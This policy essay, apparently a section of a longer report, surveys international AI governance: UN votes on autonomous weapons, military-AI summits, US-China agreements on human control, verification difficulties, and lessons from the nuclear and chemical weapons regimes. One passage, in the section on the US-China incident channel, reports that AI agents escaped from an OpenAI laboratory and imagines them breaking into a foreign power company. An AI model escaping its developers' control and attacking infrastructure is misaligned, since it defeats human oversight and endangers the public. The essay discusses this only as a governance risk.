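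### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to approve a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

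Support has hardly changed since the committee first voted on the subject in 2023, but different countries now oppose it. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports a 2023 vote of 164 to 5, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against. The United States neither opposed that resolution nor abstained. The demands have also grown. The 2025 resolution, which Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) summarises, asked the experts in Geneva to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 resolution asked states to negotiate.

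Fewer governments would accept a treaty than voted for these resolutions, because they give up little by voting for something nonbinding. The votes do show that the dispute is mainly between a few military powers and almost everyone else.

The same split appears on nuclear weapons. In 2025 the committee voted 118 to 9 to adopt a resolution on the risks of using AI in the systems that command them. According to United Nations records, the opponents included France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. All four have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not acknowledge having them.

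### The summits on responsible military AI

The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons. Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and other governments have held separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which also cover intelligence analysis, planning and logistics. Their declarations are voluntary. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a text that included human control over nuclear decisions, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

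The topics of these summits are closer than the Geneva talks to what armies now do with frontier models. An army that uses a model to plan an attack might never use an autonomous weapon, so a Geneva protocol on those weapons would not affect it. But the summits have lost support from the two countries that matter most, even though a treaty would require much more of them.

### Civilian AI at the United Nations

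In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year but do not tell governments what to do. All member states can discuss policy at the Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and again in New York in 2027.

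The founding resolution confines both bodies to the non-military domain. This probably made them easier to create, since no government had to worry that a UN expert would ask about its targeting software. The panel can therefore study whether a commercial model might escape human control, but not what happens when an army connects that model to its weapons. It also cannot say much about rivalry between states, because much of that rivalry is military.

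The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, even though military AI had been left out of the panel's work. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has since said his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI in general.

### The summits that began at Bletchley

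Britain held the first general summit on AI, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on the most advanced models. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also started the work that became the *International AI Safety Report*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they would set themselves.

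France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted in Paris in 2025, and much of the programme was about investment and access. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and focused mostly on spreading the benefits of AI, especially in poorer countries. Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, which had declined to sign in Paris, and China.

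The number of signatures grew as the emphasis moved from safety to adoption. Governments had less to object to, and countries that will never train a frontier model have good reasons to care more about access to AI than about losing control of it. The shift is still a loss for people worried about existential risk, because Bletchley was the only one of these meetings where the United States and China both signed a text that was mainly about that risk.

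### What the United States and China have agreed

Direct talks between the two countries have produced narrower promises. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay with people, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise required little of either side, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide, but it was clear which decision it covered.

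Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's version of the agreement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI. Separately, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

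The incident channel may be the most useful of these measures. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July, but broke into a Chinese power company instead of an American website. Chinese officials could mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message with technical details might prevent retaliation, if Chinese officials believed it. The channel would help with loss of control, rivalry and the risk of war at once, without requiring either country to slow down or give up a weapon.

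US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue should also help the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing such practice is difficult because a test for whether a model can design a weapon may also teach the other side how to build a model that can.

On November 19 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 promise, but the evidence for one is weak. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. Xi said only that the two countries should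 "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Even Bessent's version leaves the main question open. Centrum.cz points out that it could mean a commander approves each strike, or that one approval covers a whole operation. In the second case, an officer could launch a thousand drones that choose their own targets and still keep the promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

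The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.

### China's proposed organisation

China has also offered an alternative to American leadership on civilian AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. The offer appeals to the many governments that have had little say in how AI develops. It would also give China influence over standards, and friendly markets for its models while American export controls limit its access to chips.

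The proposal covers civilian AI and development. China abstained from the October vote on autonomous weapons and did not sign the declarations from the last two summits on military AI, so it seems most enthusiastic about global rules where they would not limit its army. The same is true of most military powers, including the United States, which also opposes new global rules for civilian AI.

### Whether separate talks help

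Holding separate talks on military and civilian AI keeps a dispute in one from stalling the other. Russia's dispute with the EU over Ukraine delayed a conference on weapons, but not the UN's work on civilian AI. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to chips, but Trump and Xi still discussed military AI three days later. Bessent insisted that human control had "nothing to do with competition".

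The separation also leaves gaps. When an army uses a commercial frontier model to plan attacks, the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to examine that use, and the Geneva experts have no reason to, because the model doesn't attack anything itself. Only the voluntary summits on military AI cover it, and the two leading AI powers have stopped signing their declarations.

Trading concessions across subjects also becomes harder. China wants American chips, and the United States might want inspections of Chinese laboratories, but no single negotiation covers both. Even if one did, the trade could fail, because many in Congress would refuse to allow the chip sales whatever China offered.

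While Trump and Xi were agreeing in Shenzhen that people should control military AI, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding treaty that would have required something similar. The United States took much the same position in both places, accepting the principle but avoiding a legal duty. Combining the two sets of talks would probably not have changed that.

### How others could check a promise

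The convention on conventional weapons has no inspectors, and neither the 2024 promise on nuclear decisions nor the Shenzhen agreement included a way to check compliance. This matters most between rivals, because in the racing models a competitor that cannot see whether the other side is holding back has less reason to hold back itself.

| Promise | What others would need to see | Main difficulty |
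|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear use | How launch orders pass through the command system | It is among a state's most closely guarded secrets |
| People are involved in major military actions | Records of who approved what, when and with what information | Armies keep these records secret, and the two sides have not defined the terms |
| No weapons that target people on their own | The software and target lists of deployed weapons | A software update can change a weapon after the inspection |
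| No training of models above a set size | Where the chips are and what they are computing | Training and ordinary customer use can look alike from outside |
| Prompt reports of AI incidents | Nothing in advance; outsiders may find a hidden incident later | Nobody can prove that there was nothing to report |

Promises about AI weapons are hard to check because the important difference is often in the software. The same drone can wait for a person to approve each strike or choose its own targets, and it looks the same either way. Investigators might learn more after an attack. For example, a drone that kept pursuing moving vehicles while its radio link was jammed was probably choosing targets itself. But investigators would have to collect that evidence on battlefields, where neither side welcomes them.

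Limits on training are easier to check because training requires large data centres. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips could reach California's threshold in about 12 days. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, it would use as much electricity as some 80,000 American homes, so it would be hard to hide from satellites or anyone watching the power grid. But an inspector who came every three months could miss several complete training runs. Inspectors would need continuous records from the chips and a way to verify them without copying the model or its data.

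Some of the tools already have supporters for other reasons. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling to China, but an international inspector could use the same technology to find where large numbers of chips are. China would have little reason to accept tracking from a rival that was using it to enforce an embargo, and might accept it only if American data centres faced the same checks.

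Any limit on AI training would have to cover armed forces. The chips that train a commercial model can also train a military one, so if military data centres were exempt, either country could move its largest training runs onto an army base. This makes a training limit the one commitment that civilian and military officials could not negotiate separately, whereas a treaty on civilian AI can work without covering weapons.

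## One framework or several

The case for one law, one regulator or one treaty depends on how far the four problems overlap. A limit on training runs, for example, would have to apply to both companies and armies, while a rule on hiring software can leave armies out. Governments have faced similar choices over trade, the environment, nuclear power and poison gas, and the results offer a rough test of the arguments.

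### The case for a broad framework

The four problems share a few control points. A small number of companies train frontier models, they need data centres full of advanced chips, and they test their models before selling them. When something goes wrong with a model, they are often the first to know. A government that can license developers, track chips, see test results and receive incident reports has some influence over all four problems. If four agencies each collected this information separately, they would compete for the same few experts.

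In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that lawmakers need not choose between addressing present and future harms. One of their examples is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers looking for toxic answers also learn how easily users can manipulate the model, how it acts in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it contains. Pre-release government checks introduced because of today's harms could also catch a more dangerous model later. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it instead of starting from nothing.

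Tokson and colleagues also expect a political benefit, because fear of catastrophe could win over people who care little about privacy or discrimination. In the distraction experiments, reading about extinction mostly left concern about present harms intact, which supports the idea that people can hold both concerns. But the experiments don't show that concern about one wins votes for action on the other, and Michael Frank predicted in 2023 that adding issues would lose votes.

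The argument is strongest for testing, where one procedure can serve two purposes. It is weaker for the other two problems, which Tokson and colleagues do not discuss. A bank can learn from a red team's report whether a model is safe to use, but a rival government won't slow down because of it.

### Why AI is a poor single target

Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) why rules that suit one kind of AI fail for another. Developers train a predictive system for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. These systems mostly help make decisions about people and raise similar worries about fairness, explanation and appeal, so one set of rules can cover hiring, credit and tenant screening.

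A generative model has no set task, so its dangers vary with its use. Children's stories may contain unsuitable material, legal drafts may leak client secrets, and code may have security holes. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it. Wang and colleagues warn that rules based on such features are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and would instead regulate uses and their effects.

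This is convincing for societal harm, but less so for existential risk. A model could escape from a laboratory before it has any use to regulate, and computing power is one of the few things a regulator can see that early. The EU AI Act covers uses and models in separate parts, and its record suggests that they need different timetables and supervisors even within one statute.

The available tools also differ by problem. A judge can order a software company to compensate a rejected job applicant but has no such power over a foreign government that steals a model.

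### Four goals and four instruments

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave a general reason why different goals need different tools. *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (Tinbergen, 1952) starts with the results a government wants and solves for the policies that would produce them, reversing the usual question of how a policy such as a tax change will affect jobs or prices. Each goal adds an equation, and each instrument, meaning something officials can adjust, adds an unknown. Independent equations generally have a solution only if there are at least as many unknowns as equations. A government with four independent goals therefore needs at least four independent instruments.

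Suppose a legislature sets a target, in points, for improvement on each of the four AI problems. It has four instruments and can choose the strength of each. The invented figures below show the effect of one unit of each instrument.

| Instrument | Existential risk | Societal harm | International competition | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models | +2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
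| Liability for harmful products | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual inspections with a rival state | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Rules for military commanders | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| **Improvement wanted** | **20** | **20** | **10** | **10** |

Licences make competition worse in this example because the rival uses the delay to catch up.

If the legislature relies on licences alone, 10 units of licensing achieve the goal for existential risk. But societal harm improves by only 10 points, military use does not improve, and competition gets 10 points worse. Doubling that to 20 units would also achieve the goal for societal harm, but would leave competition 20 points worse. No level of licensing achieves all four goals.

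The four instruments together achieve every goal exactly, with 6 units of licences, 7 of liability, 8 of inspections and 5 of rules for commanders. For existential risk, licences contribute 12 points and inspections 8. One statute could contain the licences, liability and rules for commanders, and authorise the government to negotiate the inspections. Tinbergen's rule is therefore an objection to relying on one instrument, such as a licence, for every goal, but not to putting several instruments in one law.

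The example also shows what happens without coordination. Suppose each instrument belongs to a separate agency that ignores the others. The licensing office chooses 10 units, the liability regulator 10, and the diplomats 5. Existential risk improves by 25 points and societal harm by 30, more than anyone wanted, and companies bear the cost. Competition does not improve, because the licences cancel out the inspections. Only the defence ministry gets the right result, since its rules affect no other goal and no other instrument affects military use. Real military rules are less self-contained, because an army's demands can change what developers build.

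Tinbergen's rule has limits. It applies to exact targets, and nobody can measure extinction risk in points. A government that only wants *at least* some improvement can sometimes manage with fewer instruments. The instruments must also have different effects, so a licence and an audit that do the same job to the same companies count as one. In *Problems of planning economic policy* (1998), a reprint of a 1959 article, Tinbergen called the view of central government as a single policy-maker a useful fiction. In Congress, different committees would control the instruments in the table.

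### Six trade-offs in centralising

Internationally, the question is whether one world organisation should handle AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) studied the history of other organisations and found six considerations. Two favour a central body, two count against it, and two depend on its design.

One reason to centralise AI governance is that a central body can have more political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental agreements have no such central authority and have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to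 agree on an amendment to fix this. But a strong AI body devoted mainly to trade or security could discourage safety rules, just as the WTO discouraged trade measures in environmental treaties.

A central body is also cheaper and easier to take part in. Poor countries and campaign groups can't send people to every meeting, and AI talks now take place in Geneva, New York and at several series of summits. Each forum also needs its own technical experts.

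However, large organisations are slow to create and can be brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. By contrast, AI developers release new models every few months. A central body also gives lobbyists one place to concentrate on, and if it fails, everything it handles fails with it. In December 2019, for example, the WTO's appeals body could no longer hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

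A central body must also choose between many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. AI governance faces the same difficulty because the states that lead in the technology are the least willing to accept limits on it.

Forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever organisation suits them, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer ones. But the landmine treaty came about because its supporters left a forum where talks were blocked.

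Coordination, the last consideration, doesn't clearly favour either side. A central body can stop its own departments from contradicting each other, but separate bodies sometimes learn to cooperate. Scattered trade agreements merged into the WTO over decades.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body would be worse than fragmentation, because it could block better efforts. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill gaps. By that test, the present arrangement has at least one serious gap, because only voluntary summits cover the use of commercial models to plan attacks. The evidence on the trade-offs between centralization and fragmentation consists of well-chosen examples, and nobody has counted how often central bodies do better.

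### When tying subjects together helps

Negotiators sometimes handle several subjects as one package, which political scientists call issue linkage. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding a subject can make an agreement possible, but can also prevent one that negotiators could otherwise have reached.

Suppose the United States and China discuss inspections of AI laboratories and sales of chips. The United States gains 5 points from inspections and China loses 2. China gains 4 points from chip sales and the United States loses 1. Neither deal would pass alone, because one side would lose. Together they give the United States a net gain of 4 points and China a net gain of 2. If the negotiators then add a ban on autonomous weapons, from which the United States loses 6 points and China gains 1, the United States ends up with a net loss of 2 points and rejects the whole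 package.

Some evidence suggests that linking issues can help states reach agreement. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compares successful and failed talks on European military alliances and finds that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement between 1860 and 1945, but finds no such effect between 1815 and 1859. Alliances join states that already have some reason to cooperate, so the finding may not apply to rivals.

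Countries can also use linkage to coerce each other. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the highly publicised linkage proposals came from countries trying to use their power or veto in one area to win concessions in another. Russia did something similar with New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could properly verify the other's compliance, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

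A package can also affect whether states keep their promises. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* is a theoretical paper on how many agreements states should have. Under a single agreement, a state that cheats on one subject can lose cooperation on all of them. This threat works well when the subjects are substitutes, meaning that each does part of the same job. A crisis hotline and an exchange of incident reports might be an example, because a state could manage without one of them but would be much worse off without both. The threat works poorly for complements, which are worth little without each other. A state that cheats on one of them loses most of the value of both, so it may as well cheat on both. The paper suggests giving such subjects to separate independent agencies. This advice is hard to apply to AI, because a limit on training and the tracking of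 chips are probably complements, but states would not sign the limit without some means of checking it.

World trade talks show how a package can get stuck. WTO members launched the Doha Round in 2001 on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" (WTO, *The Doha Round in brief*). Disputes over farming and other subjects then held up the rest. The rules allowed early agreements on single subjects. Third World Network, which follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries, reports that negotiators moved away from the package after a meeting in Geneva in 2011. In 2013 they reached a separate agreement on simpler customs procedures. Wilkinson, a scholar of trade governance, argues that the new approach is faster, at least for industrialised countries. Poorer countries lost some leverage, because they could no longer withhold consent on one subject to get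 something on another.

### The nuclear and chemical precedents

Two regimes for dangerous dual-use technology have lasted long enough to judge. Both have inspectors, but they separate civilian from military use differently.

| | Nuclear regime | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Agency founded in 1957, treaty in force since 1970 | In force since 1997 |
| Who may have the weapons | Five recognised powers, which promise to pursue disarmament | No member |
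| Civilian use | The agency promotes it | Legal, and members get help with peaceful chemistry |
| What inspectors check | Amounts of uranium and plutonium | Listed chemicals, factories, destruction of stockpiles |
| Who responds to a breach | Mainly the UN Security Council | Members vote, and can refer grave cases to the UN |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a case of issue linkage. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

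Each state declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the state's records, and leave seals and cameras behind. This method is good at catching theft from declared sites but poor at finding secret ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, recounts that an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. The agency then carried out inspections and reported Iran to the Security Council, since it cannot impose penalties itself.

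Promoting a technology while policing it also has risks. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency that spread access to powerful models while checking for misuse would run the same risk of diversion.

Even so, the regime has probably prevented much of what people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American promises to defend allies are also part of the reason. Disarmament has gone less well. Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American or Russian.

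The same report covers the treaty's latest review conference, which failed in May 2026, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Members could not agree even after drafters had removed a call for a successor to New START, concern about North Korea's weapons and a reference to Iran's breaches. Final documents need unanimous approval, and members last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Jiji Press attributes the latest failure to differences over disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each failure on a single regional dispute, most recently one over Iran. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions on disarmament, proliferation and civilian use.

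Inspections rest on agreements between the agency and each state, so they don't depend on these conferences. The founders linked the subjects to get a treaty but didn't make the daily work depend on everyone's continued consent. AI negotiators in the Geneva weapons talks have no such protection, because those talks require consensus.

The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates chemicals by purpose, counting any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating drinking water but not for use in a bomb. A new poison is therefore illegal as soon as someone makes it as a weapon, even if it is on no list. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Britain in 2018 was illegal even though it was unlisted. Members added such agents to the lists a year later.

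Since inspectors can't see intentions, the convention also sorts risky chemicals into three schedules, with the tightest limits on those that have few peaceful uses. Governments must declare their companies' production above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check.

By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under OPCW inspection. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a class of weapons. But Syria joined in 2013, handed over the stockpile it had declared and then used chemical weapons again. In 2021 members suspended some of Syria's rights in a vote where Russia had no veto. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

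*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the chemical weapons regime as a model that works even where production is easy to hide. Syria's record is hard to reconcile with that claim. Controls on the supply of materials are a better comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares controlling chips to controlling the ingredients for chemical weapons, and notes that chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and made by few suppliers.

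### Where the comparisons with AI fail

The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 works and lists the usual objections to the analogy. AI is software and changes fast, private companies lead its development, and governments have no shared view of its dangers like the one they formed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on them do little once someone has released a trained model.

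The review finds that the analogy is still useful, partly because of these differences. It helps researchers see what won't work, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to one work in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. China would probably view an AI treaty that froze an American lead much as the Soviet Union viewed the Baruch Plan.

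The chemical convention's focus on purposes fits societal harm and military use fairly well, and the EU AI Act's rules on hiring already work similarly. However, a user can switch a general model from one purpose to another with a sentence, while switching a factory from pesticide to nerve gas takes time and equipment. A ban on bad purposes also can't prevent loss of control, because nobody intends it. And states would find AI harder to give up than poison gas, which had limited military value and no large industry dependent on the weapons themselves.

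### Shared parts beneath separate rules

Some designs fall between one framework and four unconnected ones: different bodies would keep their own laws on hiring, weapons, exports and frontier models, but would use the same definitions, tests and incident reports. A testing institute might find that the imaginary frontier model from the hiring and targeting example can break into computer networks. The AI regulator could then require safeguards, the export office could review foreign sales, and the defence ministry could check its own copy, each under its own law.

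Internationally, Cihon and colleagues suggest a framework organisation with separate modules, so that a state could join an agreement on testing weapons without accepting one on their use. Several works in the nuclear review propose similar hybrids. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, many of whose contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, proposes a more ambitious system centred on the UN. It would draw lessons from nuclear inspections, the climate panel's scientific assessments, the WTO's dispute settlement and epidemic reporting. Each of these functions depends on consent that states can withdraw, as the WTO's appeals body shows.

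Shared definitions would prevent some contradictions, but they would also spread mistakes. If every law used the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, a biological model such as ESM3 might fall outside all of them. Separate definitions make it more likely that at least one law applies.

The criticism by Wang and colleagues applies most directly to shared tests. Evaluators can check a predictive system against known outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid. A general model has no single right result, and small changes in instructions or later training can alter its behaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation can't reliably reveal the harm it will do in a hospital or an office. The objection is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. If testers get a model to design a weapon, that matters wherever the model is used, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that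 the model is safe for an army or a bank.

Incident reports are the part most worth sharing, because the same flaw can affect civilian and military users of one model, but secrecy makes sharing them difficult. Wasil and colleagues describe how the United States rejected a way of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' confidential information. That treaty still has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it until defectors exposed the programme. Armies and AI companies have similar reasons to withhold incident reports. As a compromise, officials with security clearances could receive the military reports and pass on only the technical cause.

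Legislators would also have to settle some conflicts that common forms and tests don't resolve. A safety regulator may want to publish how testers got past a model's safeguards so that other developers can fix theirs, while an export office wants to keep the method from foreign intelligence services. Unless a law establishes which office prevails, both would receive the same finding and fight over whether to publish it.
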